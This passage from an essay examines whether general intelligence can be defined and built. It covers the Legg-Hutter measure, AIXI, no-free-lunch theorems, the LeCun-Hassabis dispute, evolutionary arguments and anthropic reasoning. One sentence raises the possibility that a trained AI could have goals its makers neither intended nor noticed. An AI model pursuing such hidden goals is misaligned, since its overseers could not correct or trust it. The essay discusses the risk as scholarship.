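Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. Agent A collects a reward of 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B collects 0.5 in the coin game and 1.0 in the maze. A's score is 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.116. B's score is 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32, or about 0.094. A scores higher, even though B collects more reward in total. A different reference machine could make the maze simpler than the coin game, and B would then score higher.

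| Reference machine | Weight of coin game | Weight of maze | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game 3 bits, maze 5 bits | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| Coin game 5 bits, maze 3 bits | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.141 |

For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. A program written for one universal computer can run on another through a translator, so changing machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits make little difference to an object that takes a million bits to describe. But changing K by two bits changes a weight in the formula by a factor of four. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the ones at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. The measure therefore depends most on simple environments, where the choice of machine can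 make the largest relative difference.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved how serious this problem is. Their proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, gives simpler environments a higher probability, and updates the probabilities after each observation. It then chooses the action that would bring the most future reward on average across the remaining hypotheses. If AIXI uses the same reference machine as the test, no agent can get a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI.

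Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. To weigh the hypotheses exactly, AIXI would have to consider every possible program, including programs that run forever without producing another observation, and no general method can identify all of those. K is uncomputable for a similar reason. People can only approximate the score, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

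To show how much the reference machine matters, Leike and Hutter start with any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing. They imagine a trap, an environment that acts normally as long as the agent does nothing but never gives any reward again once it does anything else. They then choose a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program. An AIXI that uses this machine assigns the trap a very high probability, so it does nothing as long as it expects even a tiny reward for that, and it never tests whether the trap is real. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI that uses a badly chosen one can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. On some other reference machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

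Passive prediction does not have this problem. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when an ideal predictor guesses the next digit of a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. The predictor sees the correct digit after every guess, so it gradually overcomes a bad starting point, whereas an agent that must act to gain information may never overcome one.

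Leike and Hutter acknowledge that a machine with a built-in trap is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation to and from some ordinary machine leaves the problem of choosing the ordinary machine. The requirement also might not exclude traps. For example, a machine whose trap holds the agent whenever the agent expects a reward of at least one thousandth needs at most ten additional bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

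Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without mentioning humans, but they did not find a single correct ranking of all possible minds. Anyone who uses their formula still has to decide which environments count as simple, and a person who chooses them so that the results look reasonable is probably relying on human judgement again.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a simple version. If every way of assigning n possible labels to a finite set of inputs is equally likely, then any learning algorithm, trained on any set of examples, has an expected error rate of (n − 1)/n on inputs outside that set. With two labels, every algorithm's expected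 error rate on those inputs is one half, the same as a coin toss.

Suppose there are three mushrooms, one red, one brown and one white, each either edible or poisonous, and a learner knows that the red and brown ones are edible. If every combination of edible and poisonous was equally likely to begin with, the white one is still as likely to be poisonous as edible. Knowing about the other two doesn't help, because the assumption removes every connection between the mushrooms.

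The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on average over every logically possible problem, and it means that every learner needs assumptions about the world. But it does not rule out a learner that does well on a wide range of problems in a world with regularities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible absurd when applied to real situations. If the assumption were true, no scientist could predict anything better than chance, and human intelligence would not exist.

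The *Treatise* acknowledges David Hume's objection that using past success to show that the world will stay regular is circular. But this is a problem for all learning from experience, including human learning, so it gives no special reason to doubt general intelligence. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems actually occur and how well a learner's assumptions fit them. It also notes that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple.

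### Skill or speed of learning

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent performs, regardless of how it does so. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could do well by memorising what AIXI would do for a set number of initial steps. A table of those actions exists for any number of steps, although no general procedure can fill it in. It closely resembles Ned Block's machine, a look-up table that stores an answer to everything and that Block considers unintelligent.

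The AI researcher François Chollet avoids this result in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by separating intelligence from skill. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the practice it gets) and the difficulty of generalising, which is greater the more the tasks differ from what the system has practised. If two programs start with equally little knowledge of chess and reach the same skill, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. The look-up table has enormous skill, but its builders supplied all of it and it never acquires more.

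*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces the idea, which is older than AI, to the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". The paper observes that people tend to call children gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot. Legg and Hutter had earlier noted that Woodrow's definition makes a young child who learns quickly look very intelligent, although an adult can currently do far more. Which of them ranks higher depends on how long they have to learn the task, so Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how much early success is worth compared with later success.

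Chollet's definition also relies on humans as a standard. He holds that intelligence always relates to a particular range of tasks, so people should measure general AI against human intelligence and give it similar starting knowledge. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that ordinary people find easy but that are hard to solve by memorising or by trying every possibility. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also says the approach has an advantage, since a developer cannot easily satisfy it just by collecting more training data.

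### Are humans generally intelligent?

Whether general intelligence exists became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because we cannot remember and search enough of the possible moves. LeCun had already called AGI a misnomer in a talk in Paris, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

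Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter define as performance across all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so their architecture can in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also drew a different lesson from chess. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that humans could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

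In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the best example of it. On their account, Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. They also argue that humans adapt extremely well to the tasks that mattered in their evolution but poorly to many others, and do not notice their own blind spots.

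Goldfeder and colleagues require a useful definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments. They reject Chollet's as inconsistent, because Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

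The objection to Legg and Hutter fails because their formula is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing gets the top mark. They also give some problems more weight than others, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem weights all possible problems equally. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the name "no free lunch" for a different argument, that a system with limited energy will do better on a few tasks than it would if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This is a reasonable point about resources, but it does not establish how many tasks are too many.

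Their answer to Hassabis is stronger. Even if a brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, it has finite memory, time and attention, so in practice it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay for his site The Technium. He argued that universal computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, and that in real life speed often makes the difference between life and death. A person can't, in practice, do a calculation that would take a billion years with pencil and paper.

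Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules, but this is weak evidence that human intelligence is narrow, because most rules have no pattern for any mind to discover. Consider the rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs. There are 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules can be described in a way that is more than ten bits shorter than listing all 1,024 answers. Most are in effect long lists of coin tosses. Problems with plenty of structure, such as chess or the echolocation that bats use, are better examples of human limits.

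Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Hassabis admits that every finite mind has to specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues admit that people can learn a wide range of remarkable things quickly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as expecting machines eventually to "surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call such a machine AGI, and one commenter concluded that a reasonable version of LeCun's complaint would be purely about terminology. SAI is broader still, because it includes useful tasks that humans can't do. If general intelligence means learning well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, humans have a good deal of it and an SAI would have more, but neither would have it if it means mastering everything computable.

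One important factual disagreement is over how much performance a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will predict the structures less well than a specialist. They cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed only to predict protein structures, and experiments in which training a network on several tasks at once made it worse at some of them. They also report that joint training can help when the tasks have something in common, so researchers have to measure the loss from breadth case by case.

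General intelligence could still matter even if specialists always win at their own task. People are poor at predicting protein structures in their heads, but they built AlphaFold. A general system could also build specialised tools, or it could hand each task to a specialised part of itself. Goldfeder and colleagues count the latter as specialisation, but on the behavioural reading of intelligence, a collection of specialists that works as a single system is as general as the range of things it can do.

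### One scale or many?

A definition might avoid the human standard and still assume that all minds can be ranked on one line, from less intelligent to more. Kelly denies that such a line exists, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He adds that engineers can never optimise everything at once, so an all-purpose mind, like a Swiss army knife, would do many jobs adequately but none of them excellently.

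Kelly's claim about trade-offs is open to doubt. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that the trade-offs constraining human thought need not limit artificial systems. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither constraint, so it could have both more memory and more speed than a brain. Artificial systems would still face some trade-offs, but not necessarily the ones that shaped the squirrel's brain.

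The claim that there is no single scale is harder to answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the human standard partly because it keeps moving. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until computers mastered it. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, gave a recent example in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, though he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also find the standard parochial, since humans can achieve almost nothing in interstellar space or the deep sea.

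Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose the name "strange intelligence" for minds whose strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern. One of their examples is image-recognition programs, which can confidently mislabel a picture after a change too slight for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard them as blind spots, like optical illusions in humans, and argue that one absurd error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

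If minds differ along many dimensions, an AI could progress past the human level without ever resembling a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that a system may be far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. Anyone waiting for a machine with roughly human abilities as a sign that superhuman machines are near might never see that sign.

"Smarter than humans" can still be meaningful. In the coin game and the maze, the ranking of A and B depends on the weights because each is better at one task. An agent C that collected 0.95 in the coin game and 1.0 in the maze would beat both whatever the weights. Superintelligence is close to this case, because it means being far better than humans at nearly every task on the list. People have to agree on the list, but they hardly need to decide how much each task counts.

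However, the list cannot include everything. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments, because for every agent one can invent an environment that rewards its particular behaviour and punishes any departure from it. The comparison makes sense only for a limited set of tasks that somebody cares about. This may be enough for arguments about risk, because people can name in advance the tasks that matter there, such as scientific research, persuasion and computer hacking.

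Chalmers anticipated the objection about scales in his 2010 article and offered a version of his argument that doesn't need an overall measure of intelligence. He calls a capacity G self-amplifying if an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Skill at designing AI systems is a natural candidate. A second capacity, H, tends to increase when G does, and could be any ability we care about, such as skill at scientific research. If such capacities exist and nothing intervenes, G will grow far beyond the human level and H will grow with it.

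This version replaces a dispute about the meaning of intelligence with two factual questions, whether any capacity amplifies itself and which other capacities grow with it. The idea of strange intelligence makes the second question harder, because a machine's abilities need not go together as a human's do. An AI could become much better than any human at designing AI systems and remain clumsy in an unfamiliar kitchen. Anyone who argues that such a system would be dangerous has to say which capacities the danger requires and give a reason to expect each to increase.

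## How does the argument from evolution work?

The evolutionary argument is the best-known argument that people can build an intelligent machine. The reasoning is that evolution produced human intelligence through random variation and natural selection, with no plan or foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Unlike the emulation argument, it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain, or even to know how a brain works.

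### Moravec's comparison with flight

In his 1976 essay comparing AI with the flight of birds, bats and insects, Moravec also wrote that engineers far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of their first successes.

Moravec also argued that engineers can find what evolution has found, because both can work out a complex design in pieces. The number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has six parts and each part comes in ten varieties, there are a million combinations. A designer who works out three pairs of parts separately has to try only 300, 100 for each pair, and then do some extra work to fit the pairs together. The resulting design may be less efficient than the best of the million, but the designer finds it much sooner. Moravec argued that evolution faces the same problem and took the same shortcut, building cells from proteins,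 organs from cells and animals from organs. In the 1978 version of the essay, he concluded that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

This principle is weaker than it sounds. Houseflies evolved, but no engineer in 1978 could have built one, so "not impossibly difficult" can only mean that engineers would eventually succeed. In the 1978 version, the predicted time to success was also no longer "in short order", but about as long as other technological accomplishments had taken.

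In his comments on the 1976 essay, McCarthy objected to the idea that neural networks must be the best design because animals have them, writing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If he is right, engineers have options that evolution never had. But the evolutionary argument depends on the reverse claim, that engineers can design whatever evolution can produce, and McCarthy's remark does not settle that.

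### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it. Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster.

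A critic could object that evolution depended on something people cannot reproduce, such as divine guidance or extraordinary luck. Chalmers therefore suggests inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that they concern only what evolution did by ordinary means. The critic must then reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

The qualifier doesn't remove every doubt about the second premise, because a process could be entirely mechanical, with no miracles or unusual luck, and still be too long and complicated for people to repeat. Chalmers also warned in 2010 that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, including artificial evolution. Many of the failed predictions about AI had been reasonable when people made them, and he thought their failure should make later optimists more careful.

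### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's premises leave open how people would produce AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument in two according to whether engineers would imitate evolution's method. Their argument from problem difficulty uses evolution only as evidence about how hard the problem is, and lets engineers solve it in any way they like:

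1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution produced it, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolutionary processes, engineers would not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If engineers would not find this extremely difficult, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build such a machine before long.

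In their argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers run the search themselves. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that varies candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Someone could design a paper aeroplane this way, without a computer, by folding a hundred sheets at random and throwing them all. The ten that fly furthest become the models for the next hundred, each with a small change. The scoring rule, here the distance flown, is the fitness function. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

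1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution produced it, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as produced human intelligence.
4. Therefore, people will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence by running evolutionary algorithms.

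Both arguments share their first two premises. "Not hard" means roughly that small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and that most planets with life get there. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky, the second premise is false and both arguments fail. People could not detect that luck from their own existence alone, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

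The two arguments differ in their third premise. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, this premise is a claim about computing power, which people can at least try to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward rerun of evolution was far out of reach, and they could not estimate how much computing power engineers would save by searching more cleverly. Without such an estimate, they wrote, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

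The argument's third premise is that if blind search can solve a problem, engineers can too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest thinking of this as the claim that a search of the space of possible algorithms will find a human-level one without too much trouble. But engineers and evolution search that space differently. A small mutation in DNA and a small edit to a program do not lead to the same new designs, so a design that evolution reaches easily could be hard for programmers to reach, or the reverse.

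### How much confidence in engineers does the argument need?

Accepting the third premise of the argument from problem difficulty requires fairly strong optimism about engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Simply assuming it would mean assuming much of the conclusion. Too much optimism, however, makes the appeal to evolution unnecessary. If engineers can solve even extremely difficult problems, they will build human-level AI whether or not blind search could have found it.

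An example with invented numbers shows who has a reason to care about evolution. Three people start out thinking that intelligence is equally likely to be hard or not hard for evolution to produce, then learn that it is not hard.

| View of engineers | Chance engineers succeed if it is hard | Chance engineers succeed if it is not hard | Overall chance before learning | Overall chance after learning |
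|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Moderate | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the moderate, who thinks that engineers can usually match what blind search achieves but not do much more, changes an opinion. That view seems sensible, but it is a claim about what engineers can do, so its support has to come from cases in which they tried to match something that had evolved. Flight is the most famous case, so the comparison with flight is part of the evidence for the third premise as well as an illustration of it.

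### What aviators learned from birds

Wilbur Wright made the same kind of argument about flight long before Moravec. In a 1909 court deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, he recalled that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and his brother came to doubt this because insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, with "the most dissimilar body structures", were flying every day. This variety strengthens the inference, because if many different kinds of body can fly, flight probably doesn't depend on a feature unique to one of them.

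The same animals had led the geologist Joseph LeConte to the opposite conclusion. In *A Flying Machine* (Popular Science, 1888), he argued that natural selection had perfected birds over immense ages, yet no flying animal weighed much more than 50 pounds. He thought birds were far better flying machines than anything people could hope to make, so no artificial machine above that weight could fly. Since even the smallest machine, with its fuel and an engineer on board, would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, he concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible.

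The Wrights' aeroplane of 1903 weighed more than 700 pounds with its pilot. LeConte had assumed that no one could do better than the best evolution had done. Birds were an existence proof, a case that shows something is possible but not how common, easy or typical it is. They showed that flight at least as good as theirs was possible, but didn't set an upper limit.

Birds did provide one important design idea. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wright told Chanute, an engineer who had written a history of flying machines, that buzzards tipped by a gust seem to regain their balance by twisting their wingtips. Wright planned to build the same twist into his own machine. Much else about birds turned out to be a distraction. An 1897 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article devoted sixteen pages to the movements of birds, insects and flying fish, in the hope that people could recreate them,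 according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series on the history of technology. According to another episode of the series, people learned to fly by gradually shedding their knowledge of birds.

The inference "birds fly, so flight is possible" is much safer than "birds flap, so a machine that flaps will fly". *Failure by Analogy*, a LessWrong post, criticises the second kind of reasoning in AI, where people had expected neural networks to work because they resembled the brain. One reader replied that flapping was still a reasonable first guess, as long as nobody assumed it was correct.

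Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the history of flight to answer the objection that brains are too complex to match. In its example, a sceptic from before the invention of aeroplanes points out that birds flap while the proposed machines have fixed wings and propellers, and that real flight may depend on tiny eddies of air around the feathers. Engineers went on to carry passengers across oceans without reproducing any of this, though early aeroplanes could not hover, turn within their own length or land on a ceiling, as insects can. Engineers matched the ability that people wanted and left out the rest, and AI developers could do the same with the brain. However, it is hard to know in advance what to leave out. People learned only by building machines that twisting the wing tips mattered and flapping did not.

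People also couldn't tell from watching birds what the early flying machines lacked. Moravec thought it was power. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" for an aircraft with too little power for its weight, but that even a shingle will fly with enough power, and he used this to argue that AI needed much faster computers. Wright had told Chanute almost the opposite, that "what is chiefly needed is skill rather than machinery". Wright admired the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal for realising that balance was the first problem to solve, when others were fitting expensive engines to machines that nobody could control. AI researchers had a similar disagreement, and the existence of human brains doesn't settle whether they needed faster computers or better theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy, who thought existing computers were good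 enough, jokingly put the theoretical breakthroughs still needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

The comparison with flight does not support Moravec's phrase "in short order". People have always watched birds, but for nearly all of human history they could not build an aeroplane. People also choose flight as an example because it succeeded. The Engines of Our Ingenuity mentions some cases that had not succeeded when the episode was written, including submarines that swim like fish. To support the moderate's view of engineers properly, someone would have to count the failures too.

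### Producing a mind without understanding one

The evolutionary argument is much stronger when people use it to refute a claim about what intelligence requires. Evolution is not intelligent and has no theories, yet it produced humans. Contrary to what some people think, then, an intelligent system can arise without an intelligent designer or somebody with a theory of intelligence. This reasoning needs only the first premise, because one success is enough, even if evolution produces intelligence on just one planet in a trillion.

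The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes the title of *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* from a nineteenth-century critic, who summarized Darwin's theory as the claim that to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how ...". Dennett finds the same inversion in Turing's work, because a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, just as a clerk can sort invoices without knowing what they are for.

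Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the point to AI in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To readers who doubt that people could build such a system without understanding intelligence, they reply that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. They add that AI developers have made their recent progress with gradient descent, a training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its error. This method doesn't require developers to understand intelligence. They leave open whether understanding it would help in practice.

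This removes one obstacle, but it does not guarantee that engineers can succeed without a theory. Evolution worked without understanding through billions of years of trials, and engineers would need a substitute for those trials. They would also need a way to recognise progress. Someone can improve a paper aeroplane without knowing aerodynamics by measuring how far each version flies, but intelligence is much harder to measure than distance. A mind that scores well could still have goals that its makers neither intended nor noticed.

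### What did evolution produce?

Every version of the argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence. But many of the achievements that make humans look so intelligent, such as algebra and space travel, came long after the human brain evolved. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of human ability to culture, the knowledge and skills that people copy from one another and pass on.

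*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that builds on Henrich's book, applies this to AI. Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although they are clumsy for arithmetic and have no zero. No one there invented a better system, and Europeans eventually learned one from translations of Arabic texts. Arctic explorers starved because they didn't know how to hunt, dress and build shelters as the Inuit did. The essay concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none".

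If this is right, a single evolved brain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the working example of human-level ability would be a brain together with thousands of years of accumulated culture. People guided the growth of that culture. Moravec described cultural evolution as trial and error directed by people's ability to predict what would happen. Evolution therefore shows that a brain can arise without an intelligent designer, but it doesn't show that cultural products such as calculus can.

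Moravec recognized part of this in 1976, when he wrote that modern humans were "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet" and owed their power to culture. By 1978 he had changed "probably" to "perhaps". McCarthy thought that humans probably were the most intelligent individually.

The evidence doesn't settle how much of the gap is due to culture. *How Smart Are Humans?*, another online essay, suggests that people might be only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, and that an inborn capacity for complex language accounts for most of the rest of the gap. It cites children who grew up among animals and seemed no better than animals at solving problems. A reader objects in the comments that the best-documented children without language may have been developmentally disabled. The essay's author also concedes that Genie, a girl isolated for her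 first thirteen years, was severely abused, so her difficulties cannot show what a lack of language does by itself.

Animals raised around human culture are more informative. Chimpanzees and gorillas have learned some sign language and tool use from people, but none has learned algebra. *How Smart Are Humans?* replies that they may lack the motivation to study rather than the ability. However, general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, and an animal that cannot get itself to study will not learn them. *Limits to Learning* also accepts that evolution adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly. The claim that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ therefore goes too far. Humans evolved to learn exceptionally well, though perhaps a human alone would not have invented much.

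Engineers can also give an AI access to culture. Much of what people worked out over thousands of years, including arithmetic and medicine, is available as text, and developers already train language models on it. *Limits to Learning* compares this training to the way people learn by imitation. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that machines should benefit from culture even more than people do. Bringing a student up to the level of an exceptional teacher takes years and often fails, but developers can copy a trained AI. The objection from culture thus weakens the evidence from a single brain, but it also makes the engineers' task look easier.

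Imitation gets a learner only as far as existing knowledge, and *Limits to Learning* argues that going further takes slow trial and error in the real world. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game go, surpassed centuries of human experience in days, but it could create as much practice as it needed by playing against itself. The Wright brothers couldn't generate practice that way. They began by asking the Smithsonian Institution for the best books on flight, but Wilbur later estimated that ninety per cent of what people had written on the subject was false, so they had to run tests to find out which parts were true.

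## Could human intelligence have been a lucky accident?

The evolutionary argument fails if evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, and our existence cannot rule this out. Shulman and Bostrom consider an extreme case in which such intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as we do.

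This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A reporter who interviews only lottery winners never meets anyone who lost, so she cannot work out the odds of winning from her interviews.

Nobody could have looked for human intelligence on Earth and found it missing, but evidence about other traits does not have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with the sonar that bats and dolphins use. People could exist without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth. Suppose we start by giving equal odds to two possibilities, that sonar exists on 1 per cent of planets with civilisations or that it exists on 100 per cent of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely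 as the first.

### Is your own existence evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether your existence alone is evidence of anything. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

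Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers in your reference class, the group of people you might have turned out to be. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being there if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely given heads, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

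Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you first treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number you should think tails 100 times as likely. Learning the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

| Assumption | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads afterwards |
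|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Self-sampling and self-indication each have simple cases in their favour. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) describes a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Prisoners guessing the colour of their own cell should presumably be 90 per cent confident that it is blue, as self-sampling recommends. Shulman imagines a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one number for heads or a hundred for tails. Anyone whose phone rings has good reason to suspect tails. People who accept self-indication treat existing as similar to getting the call. A critic can reply that people who get no call still exist and can notice that their phone is silent, whereas nobody can notice that they don't exist.

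The two assumptions give very different results for evolution. Under self-sampling, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the odds that intelligence evolves easily, because every member of the class lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, whether success is common or almost impossible. Self-indication multiplies those odds by about 10^1000, because easy evolution implies more observers like us by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom note that other evidence could hardly compete with this. Even if it made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who accepted self-indication should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard.

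However, the self-indication assumption seems to favour intelligence being moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible, so that it evolves fairly reliably but only after several billion years. The assumption favours hypotheses that predict more observers in our exact position, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually arose early, fewer planets would have a late civilisation like ours. If it were very common, someone might have colonised Earth before humans evolved.

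Many people distrust self-indication because it settles large questions about the world with almost no evidence. If you give any probability above zero to the idea that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, self-indication requires you to become certain of it. It can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into extreme confidence, because an advanced civilisation could simulate enormous numbers of people. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, the theory that every planet has a vast number of copies of itself "on other planes". Under self-indication, even a silly theory like this would become hard to refute if it included enough copies.

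Self-sampling also has strange results. The best known is the Doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably not last long, because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational selection effects*, found even more counterintuitive consequences and proposed a modified principle to avoid them. Several philosophers have adopted self-indication because it cancels the Doomsday argument.

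Anyone who accepts self-indication can dismiss the objection from luck, but the principle is so disputed that resting a claim about biology on it would be unwise. The other evidence is worth examining without assuming self-indication.

### Intelligence on other branches

The selection effect guarantees that human-level intelligence, and whatever it required, evolved at least once in our own lineage, but not that any of it evolved in other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages, can therefore provide evidence about how hard a trait is to evolve.

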